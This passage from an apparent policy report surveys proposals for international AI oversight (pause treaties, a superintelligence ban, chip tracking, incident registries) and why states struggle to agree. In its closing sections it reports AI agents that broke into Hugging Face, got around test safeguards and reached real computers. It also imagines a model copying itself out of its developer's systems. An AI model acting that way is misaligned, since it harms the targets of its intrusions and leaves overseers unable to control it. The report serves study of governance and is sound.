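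Belfield also warns that states might smuggle chips or build their own chip industry, and that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia might resent a system that allows some countries to have the technology and not others. He judged the amount of smuggling to be small when he wrote, but a later account of the American controls describes it as extensive.

### A treaty with a power to pause

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and combined the parts they found most convincing into a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". Like most of those proposals, it would apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The thresholds in earlier plans ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Scholefield and colleagues give no number and would let the national institutes set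 and revise the threshold.

Institutes or other public bodies would test models above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to their inner workings. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security, risk management and safety culture (whether staff at every level put safety first). The IAEA assesses safety culture at nuclear plants by reading documents and interviewing employees. The treaty would cover both military and civilian models, and the United States and China would both have to join.

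If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, its state would have to make sure that the developer paused. But the condition for a pause is not fully worked out. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model does *not* pose an unacceptable risk, yet they require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. Many models would meet neither condition, since tests cannot prove a model safe. Scholefield and colleagues also do not specify whose verdict would count if the American and Chinese institutes disagreed.

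The gap reflects a dispute about the burden of proof, which Scholefield and colleagues describe. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous before anyone stops it. He points out that a model that can answer biology questions cannot necessarily help a novice make a weapon. He would therefore start from evidence that would persuade almost any politician, such as a study measuring how much a model helps novices, and design practical tests that approximate that evidence.

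Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted treaties, think developers should have to prove that their models are safe, as companies must in other dangerous industries. American nuclear regulators, for instance, set a goal that a reactor's chance of core damage stay below 1 in 10,000 per year. Miotti and Wasil accept that developers cannot yet explain how their models reach conclusions, so a strict version of the rule is not possible today.

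If the treaty requires governments to prove that a model is dangerous, developers can continue with every model whose risk is uncertain. Requiring developers to prove safety instead would stop nearly all development above the threshold if nobody can yet prove a frontier model safe.

### An agreement to stop before superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, argues that governments should stop nearly all frontier development. Its researchers wrote a draft treaty, with commentary, to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every intellectual task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its rules on the size of a training run. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a separate limit for further training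 of an existing model.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Free |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs approval, and inspectors monitor it |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 | Banned |

The ban would begin at a tenth of the training computation at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. It would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems for uses such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

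The United States and China would form an executive council and decide by consensus. A technical body under them would track chips and watch training. For a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer would hand over its code, data and estimate of the computing power. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run on site. The technical body could pause the run if it saw something alarming.

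Tests have only a supporting role. The technical body could evaluate permitted models to learn how much ability a given amount of computing power now produces, and then adjust the limits. It would share at most a summary with member states, unless its director thought publishing details would reduce the chance of human extinction. A market state would therefore learn little about any particular model.

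Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 would reach the approval threshold of 10^22 operations in about a week and the ban threshold of 10^24 in about two years. Someone with a cluster just under the limit could therefore fairly easily carry out a run without the required approval, but would find it hard to carry out a banned one.

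Better training methods would weaken this protection. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a developer could match today's 10^24-operation run with about 3.7 × 10^22 operations, which would take the same sixteen chips less than four weeks. A single discovery, the transformer design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. The draft would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train.

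If a state broke the rules, the council could demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb a state's facilities, even if that state had not joined. A member could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once, and describe a possible path in six stages.

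1. The United States and China jointly renounce certain uses of AI, such as being the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems each year, and tell each other about large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and try out ways of checking them.
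4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely.
6. Governments allow its development under shared controls.

The two countries are far from the fourth stage, but they carried out a small part of the second when they announced their channel for AI incidents.

### What inspectors could check now

All the designs except the consortium depend on knowing who has advanced chips and how they use them. Scholefield and colleagues rank the ways of checking this from most to least feasible: customs and financial records, observation from a distance, inspections, and devices built into chips. Interviews and intelligence would supplement all four.

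| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, customs and financial records | Who bought chips, and how many | Usable now, but misses smuggled chips |
| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centres are | Usable now, but not for small clusters |
| Inspections | Whether the declared chips are there and untouched | Familiar from nuclear and chemical treaties, not yet set up for AI |
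| Interviews, whistleblowers and spies | Secret training or research | Usable now, with uneven results |
| Devices in the chips | Where a chip is and what kind of work it does | Mostly still research |

Belfield thinks reports from only six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin a register of the most advanced chips. Counting would start at the factory, and each chip would get its own number. If a chip went missing, the last registered holder would be responsible, and random audits would make false reports risky.

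A register of new chips would not cover those already sold. Scher and colleagues argue that these older chips would still matter even when newer ones outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, not on their share of the total. They propose that police and intelligence agencies search for existing clusters. They do not trust voluntary declarations, because each government would assume the other was hiding some.

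Satellites and electricity records can reveal a data centre as large as a frontier developer needs. They would not help much in finding sixteen chips in an office, so the low limit in the superintelligence draft would be much harder to police than a limit aimed only at the largest data centres.

Inspectors could visit a declared site and check that nobody had moved the chips or tampered with them. A member that suspected a secret site could request a "challenge inspection" at short notice. Under the superintelligence draft, the host state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council would first have to approve by consensus, and the United States and China both sit on it, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues took the idea, avoids this problem by letting an inspection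 go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it.

The draft partly remedies this by having the United States and China each also run an independent check with their own intelligence services. The IAEA has long benefited from such help, including satellite images and documents that governments gave it about Iran's undeclared nuclear work. A government can learn from intelligence that its rival is cheating but may still lack evidence it can show to others.

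Satellites cannot detect violations of a ban on AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could interview many of them and protect those who report violations, including by offering asylum abroad. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs they monitor. These checks would probably work better against a large secret project than against a few people with a good idea.

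The chip devices would replace some of the visits. To locate a chip, an inspector's computer would send it a coded question and time the answer. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so an answer from 1,000 kilometres farther away takes at least 6.7 milliseconds longer. The owner could delay an answer but not speed it up, so a quick reply would prove that the chip was near.

It is hard to learn what a chip is doing without seeing its owner's secrets. Scher and colleagues want devices that can distinguish training a new model from running an existing one, but they expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first. Older chips might need new parts or replacement, and an owner could refuse a software update. Given these limits, governments could probably begin monitoring the largest data centres fairly soon, but could not yet rely on remote checks to enforce a worldwide ban.

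### Objections and replies

Inspections could help rivals spy. In the 1990s American drug companies, fearing the loss of trade secrets, lobbied against inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons. Belfield would therefore have inspectors look only at randomly chosen chips in the largest data centres. Scher and colleagues would have them read sensitive data inside the developer's own secure building. But their draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments, so a developer's code might still reach a rival government.

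Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead if it stopped while others could catch up. They estimated in 2025 that if it paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, so they insist that both countries stop. Their argument will persuade a government only if it believes that superintelligence would be uncontrollable whoever built it. A government that expects to control it will see the lead as a reason to continue. Belfield's plan would require less of the United States, since it would let frontier training continue and favour countries that already have access to chips.

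Governments could abuse the powers the superintelligence draft would give them, which include tracking researchers and gathering chips in a few places. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people with unrivalled power. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers and joint control.

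That reply does not address the use of force. A member could attack based on its own interpretation of "credible evidence", and the council would review the attack afterwards. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter's text refers to an armed attack, and building a data centre is not one. Members could agree not to treat such strikes on each other as aggression, but they could not waive the rights of a state that never joined.

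Stopping would also mean giving up benefits, such as new medicines that future general-purpose models could help find, and the halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues would limit the loss by allowing specialised systems and existing models. They think a 10% chance of extinction would justify the remaining loss. Readers who put the chance far lower, or who expect better models to reduce other dangers, could reasonably reject the proposal. The treaty with a power to pause would give up fewer benefits, because it stops only the models that fail.

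Negotiating an international body may take too long. Just Security's opinion article *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* warns against waiting through a decade of ratification, which it says the IAEA went through. The agency actually existed a year after a conference approved its statute in 1956, but its inspections took much longer to develop. The first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and states agreed on the model text for wider inspections in the early 1970s.

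Just Security proposes starting with a network of national institutes, including China's, that would have to share information about cross-border incidents within 24 to 48 hours. The network would be quicker to set up, but it would deal with harm only after it began. MIRI replies that political will can appear suddenly after a crisis or near miss, and that governments will then need to have a text ready.

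The most serious technical objection is that tests are too unreliable to justify a halt. Scores depend on the test set-up, as the Network's pilot showed, and testers cannot anticipate every way a model might do harm. A developer ordered to stop work worth billions of dollars would dispute the test, probably with its government's help. Unreliable tests are a bigger problem for the Conditional AI Safety Treaty than for the other designs, because its main power depends on the institutes' verdict.

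Scher and colleagues argue that if nobody can tell in advance when a model will become dangerous, governments should cap the computing power used for models, which they can measure, and leave a wide safety margin. Such a cap is easier to check than a limit based on abilities, but it stops harmless models along with dangerous ones and needs frequent revision. A treaty could combine the two approaches by using computing power to decide which models to examine closely, and halting only those that show an ability the parties had described beforehand. Developers would then know the rule in advance, but inspectors could still miss an ability nobody had thought to describe.

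### Who wants such a body?

In mid-2023, academics, companies and the UN secretary-general all suggested something like an IAEA for AI. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the world "urgently" needed such a body that could respond quickly as circumstances change, according to Just Security. In July, President Stubb of Finland said a global body to govern AI was the next stage, the news agency Anadolu reported.

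The September 2026 call asked UN members only to explore a new institution, but the two leaders who started it had the IAEA in mind as a model. Støre, Norway's prime minister, compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb told Politico that he personally preferred a similar agency within the UN system, but wanted to keep other options open so that people would not reject it just for being part of the UN. The Korean broadcaster SBS interpreted this as a reference to President Trump's distrust of the UN in *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*.

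These remarks show interest in the nuclear model but leave its hardest questions open, including whether inspectors could enter an American data centre or stop a training run. Altman's wish for a fast response is as consistent with a network for incident reports as with an inspectorate. Støre also hoped that the G7, a group of rich democracies, and Britain's G20 presidency would take up the issue. He described both groups as more focused than the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. China belongs to the G20 but not the G7, so the choice of forum could determine whether the new body starts with both the United States and China, the countries it would most need to inspect.

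## Why states have not agreed

States have not agreed on who should test frontier models partly because some governments mistrust each other. But even friendly states would have trouble agreeing, because a measure that benefits them as a group may not be worthwhile for any one of them to take on its own.

### Who pays for a test that protects everyone?

Suppose a test programme costs 60 and is worth 15 to each of ten states, because developers fix the dangers it finds. The total benefit would be 150, but a state that paid for the programme alone would spend 60 to get 15, so no state funds it alone. Each would rather free ride, benefiting from a programme that others pay for.

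If the ten states split the cost equally, each would pay 6 to get 15, a net gain of 9. But any of them could refuse to pay and still get its 15, provided the others carried on. Leaving stops being worthwhile once only five states are paying. Each of the five spends 12 to get 15, but if one left, the other four would have to pay 15 each and would have no reason to continue, so the state that left would lose the programme too. A group of five could therefore keep paying, although every state would prefer to be outside it.

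Now suppose one state values the programme at 70, perhaps because it has more to lose from an attack. It will pay the full cost of 60 itself, and the other nine will benefit for free. Britain is in a somewhat similar position, since it pays for an unusually well-funded institute and publishes some of the findings. But the other states then depend on the payer, which can choose which dangers to test for and can stop paying.

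*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds the same problem in preparing for AI failures. Everyone benefits a little from preparation, but the burden falls on those who slow development, limit a release or keep staff on standby. The paper also cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players had to contribute enough together to avoid a disaster. When players were unsure where the threshold for disaster was, contributions collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate. Governments are in a similar position with AI, because nobody knows how capable a model has to be before it could cause a catastrophe.

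Still, the cost of testing is probably not the main obstacle for rich countries. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies will make $527 billion of capital investments in 2026, far more than even the British institute's budget. A government stands to lose more if a bad test result forces it to delay a valuable model while a competitor releases its own.

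### Slowing down while a rival does not

In a race, one state's restraint directly benefits its rival, whereas a free rider only fails to help. In the invented example below, two rival states can each wait until tests are finished or release a model immediately. The numbers are the value of each choice to a state that is confident it can control its own models.

| The state's choice | If the rival waits | If the rival releases |
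|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 | 0 |
| Release | 10 | 3 |

Releasing is better whatever the rival does. Both states therefore release and get 3, though each would get 8 if both waited.

Suppose both governments then come to believe that an untested model might escape control and harm their own people. Releasing while the rival waits is now worth less, say 6. This makes waiting the better choice if the rival also waits, but releasing is still better if the rival releases. Each government will therefore wait without a threat of punishment, as long as it is sure that the other is waiting.

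*The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026), an opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, describes the real rivalry in similar terms. Washington fears that binding rules would weaken American companies while China advances, and Beijing has strategic reasons to resist rules that others wrote. The article concludes that this mistrust strengthens the case for internationally verified standards. This conclusion holds if both governments fear their own models. If they do not, verification would only show each government that the other was cheating, and they would also need a penalty of more than 2 to make waiting worthwhile.

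States also find verification hard to accept. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot agree to checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. They also think the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry through a treaty when it could do so through domestic regulation. The two governments have since announced a channel for AI incidents, but incident warnings reveal much less than inspections would.

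Companies face the same pressure. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said even worried developers are afraid to slow down because rival companies or countries could get ahead. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* reports that nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition grew. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has allowed for lowering its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This protects a careful company from falling behind, but it could let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone.

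Robert Trager, who led the 2023 proposal to certify states, also blames mistrust between the United States and China for blocking a binding treaty, according to *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian news report on his recent article in *Foreign Affairs*. He now proposes that a summit declaration create the certifying organisation within months, as the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989. But the organisation's standards would include strict oversight of AI that improves itself, which is probably the work the two countries are least willing to slow down.

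### The most useful findings are the hardest to share

The more specific a finding is, the more it helps both other governments and attackers. Suppose testers discover a series of questions that gets a model to supply a missing step in making a pathogen. They could tell every health ministry that the model "poses some biological risk", which would be safe but nearly useless. If they also sent the questions, each ministry could check the result and decide how worried to be, but a single leak would give an attacker the method.

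Mengesha suggests sharing such material by giving recipients different levels of access, keeping it in controlled systems, or releasing it after a delay. But restricted access tends to leave out the states that know least, and delay makes a warning less useful.

Governments often lack the necessary information about AI systems. Developers run most of the tests, and Wilkinson and colleagues point out that developers have reasons to withhold what they know about their systems' capabilities (for commercial advantage) and weaknesses (for security).

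Secrecy makes the other obstacles worse. A state that cannot see the evidence does not know whether a test programme would benefit it, so it has less reason to pay for one. A state that cannot see inside a rival's laboratories has to guess whether the rival is holding back.

### Unequal capacity in 24 countries

A state that cannot test models has little to offer in a negotiation and no way to check what others tell it. It may also be reluctant to make demands. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that many developing countries depend on American or Chinese technology, and care more about access to computing power and data than about writing their own rules.

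The most detailed recent comparison of countries is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led the project, which covered 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income ones and three poorer ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India).

For each country, researchers looked for public evidence of 130 facts, such as whether the law requires anyone to report AI incidents. They grouped the facts into 22 indicators and graded each country on each one. The two highest grades, S and A, mean a country has "relatively stable arrangements". To get an A for cross-border warnings and exercises, for example, a country must have taken part in a multinational exercise involving AI since January 2024. It must also have either signed an agreement to share information on AI risks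 or issued safety advice jointly with a foreign institution.

| Indicator | Countries with stable arrangements, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Spotting and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies and shared standards | 14 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
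| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | 5 |

Twice as many countries have stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies as for warning each other and holding joint exercises. Fewer than 40% of countries have stable arrangements for red-teaming and testing whole systems. High-income countries did better overall. The other two income groups did about equally well, but the poorest group has only three countries, so that comparison means little.

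The World Internet Conference recommends that states first exchange methods and run joint evaluations, and only gradually explore mutual recognition. Evaluators would state their test conditions and limits, and distinguish a model's dangerous abilities from the risk that remains with its safeguards on. To handle incidents, countries would use common reporting forms, name specialist contacts, set response deadlines and hold exercises like the one the World Health Organization ran for disease outbreaks in April 2026.

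This order makes sense because states can find out whether they trust a foreign laboratory before they depend on it. But the Network's members have run joint tests since 2024 without reaching mutual recognition, and the recommendations include no criterion for moving from one stage to the next.

The results have several limitations, some of which the study acknowledges. A "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so a country that holds secret exercises with its allies would look unprepared. The study also excludes military AI. The higher grades usually require records of action, but not proof that the action worked. France, Germany and Italy all get credit for the same EU laws.

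The researchers also considered the availability of public information when choosing the countries, so the 24 are probably better prepared than the world as a whole. The contributors include staff of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which build models themselves. The evidence stops at 31 August 2026, before the autumn's declarations. The count of seven therefore reasonably suggests that routine cooperation is rare, but it is too rough to show which countries are ready.

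### Does agreement need a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress may become possible only when the cost of doing nothing is too great to ignore, which probably means after a crisis. They group the barriers to agreement under four headings:

- **Geopolitical deadlock.** The United States and China put national advantage first, while the EU and Britain have moved from safety towards competitiveness.
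- **Weak institutions.** UN bodies usually cannot enforce anything, and the need for consensus tends to water down what they agree. The United States has also left several international organisations.
- **Companies with more money and knowledge than their regulators.** Governments often rely on what developers choose to report.
- **Disagreement about facts.** People trust governments, the media and scientists less than they did, so states struggle to agree on what counts as evidence.

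In a crisis, leaders have to decide quickly and opponents find it harder to block them. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, for instance, governments agreed on nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had held up. They negotiated at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already existed.

Wilkinson and colleagues examine three later crises. The financial crisis of 2007–08 wiped out more than $2 trillion in assets and hit all the major economies at once. In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it cost Britain's health service £92 million. COVID-19 killed over 7 million people by official counts, and the true number is probably several times higher.

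They conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if it meets four conditions. The table's last column applies them to the AI incidents of 2026.

| Condition | Financial crisis | WannaCry | COVID-19 | AI incidents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear problem and cause | Yes | Yes, a known software flaw | No, states disputed its origin | Partly, since experts disagree about why agents misbehaved |
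| Similar harm to all major powers | Yes | Widespread but uneven | Worldwide, but states blamed each other | No, the known damage was small |
| Experts whom people trust | Yes | Yes | Often not | Mostly, on cybersecurity |
| A body ready to coordinate | Central banks and the G20 | In Britain, but not internationally | The World Health Organization, with no power to enforce | The Network and the UN panel, without emergency powers |
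| Result | New banking rules and a Financial Stability Board | British reforms, little international change | A weak agreement on pandemics | Non-binding declarations and a US–Chinese channel |

The financial crisis is also a warning to countries that stay out of such negotiations. Developing economies suffered from it but had little influence over the new rules.

These cases show that a crisis can help, but not that agreement requires one. Wilkinson and colleagues chose them to illustrate different kinds of response. To find out whether a crisis is necessary, they would also have had to study agreements that states reached without one. They mention one possible example, the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which governments agreed to phase down a group of industrial gases, using a text that the United States had led in drafting years before. They do not link this agreement to any sudden disaster.

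### What happened in 2026

Events since the paper appeared in March provide a partial test. OpenAI called its agents' attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). OpenAI agents also tried to get information from dozens of institutions, including the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The Indian Express editorial *AI safety cannot be left to Silicon Valley* noted that the immediate damage seemed limited but that governments had not detected the agents.

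The incidents influenced politicians. After OpenAI's disclosure, US congressman Greg Casar called for mandatory independent testing and international cooperation, according to Henrys in *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'*. Two months later, the leaders behind the September call cited AI systems that had got around test safeguards and gained access to real computers. But the leaders made no binding commitments, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes.

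The contribution of the incidents themselves is harder to judge. Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to restart their talks on AI in May, before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Coxon's public warning came shortly before the September call, and Common Dreams reports that his post drew 153 million views in 36 hours. Leaders may have been responding to the warnings as much as to the damage.

The events of 2026 therefore fit the argument fairly well, because incidents that met few of the four conditions produced promises but no binding rules. However, the argument is difficult to disprove, because its supporters can say that any incident that led to no treaty was too small. Stronger evidence against it would be a binding agreement without a disaster, or a disaster that met all four conditions and still produced nothing.

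### Preparing before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis, and they call their own approach second-best. Their advice is mostly about having things ready:

- Governments should draft agreements now, with a fixed core and separate parts for different emergencies. "Red lines", or agreed limits on acceptable risk, would set off particular steps.
- National institutes should get a formal role in emergencies and the money to carry it out. The Network could host teams of experts who respond to incidents across borders.
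- National laws should give governments emergency powers that begin under defined conditions and remain subject to the courts.
- Developers should build in ways to stop a system, and outside groups should watch for unusual behaviour.
- States should set up private channels, practise with scenarios, and plan how to investigate a crisis jointly so that they can agree on its cause.

Most of these steps would be useful even if no crisis came, so a government can take them without accepting the prediction. By December, states had made little progress on them. The US–Chinese channel is a start on the last step, but draft treaties such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's come from researchers. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Henrys quotes, said after the July disclosure that developers and government evaluators had no working arrangements to contain and monitor escaped AI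 and to tell those affected. Ó hÉigeartaigh told the New York Times that "there are no adults in this room" (quoted in Parekh's 2026 newsletter post *AI*).

Mengesha is reluctant to wait for a disaster. Nuclear safety and public health bodies learned to coordinate over decades, partly from their failures, but an AI failure could be too severe or too sudden for governments to learn that way.

The safety policies that AI companies publish do not fill this gap. They focus on preventing harm by specifying what a company will do when its own model reaches a threshold, such as adding safeguards or delaying a release. They do not cover what other companies or governments should do if prevention fails. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but fails to make itself more capable. Cloud companies and governments would have to work out their responses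 during the emergency, without knowing what the others planned.

Mengesha proposes a public registry of such plans:

1. An independent panel chooses scenarios and describes the possible harm.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file their responses in a standard form. Each states what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it has set aside.
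3. The registry's staff compare the plans and look for gaps and duplicated work.
4. Exercises and real incidents show which plans need to change.

Suppose a released model starts breaking into hospital computers. A national institute might be counting on a cloud company to suspend the accounts involved, while the company plans to wait for an order from its own government. With a registry, staff could find this mismatch in advance and ask that government who would issue the order.

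An organisation might file an impressive plan and never carry it out. Mengesha would reward good plans with benefits such as access to public computing power, and could require a deposit that an organisation loses if it fails to act. The deposit seems important because many companies have reportedly moved their own thresholds. The proposal is untested, and Mengesha warns that companies might influence the choice of scenarios and that a full registry could make everyone overconfident.

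A registry would probably work best for states that would wait if their rivals did, because they could learn more about what the others intend. It would be much less useful for a state that wants to win the race, which has no reason to file an honest plan. Mengesha accepts that worldwide coordination is unrealistic for now. A registry could instead start in one country, among a few companies, or between two governments, with procedures similar enough to connect later. One suggested pair is Britain and the United States, whose cooperation on testing ran into trouble in September 2026.
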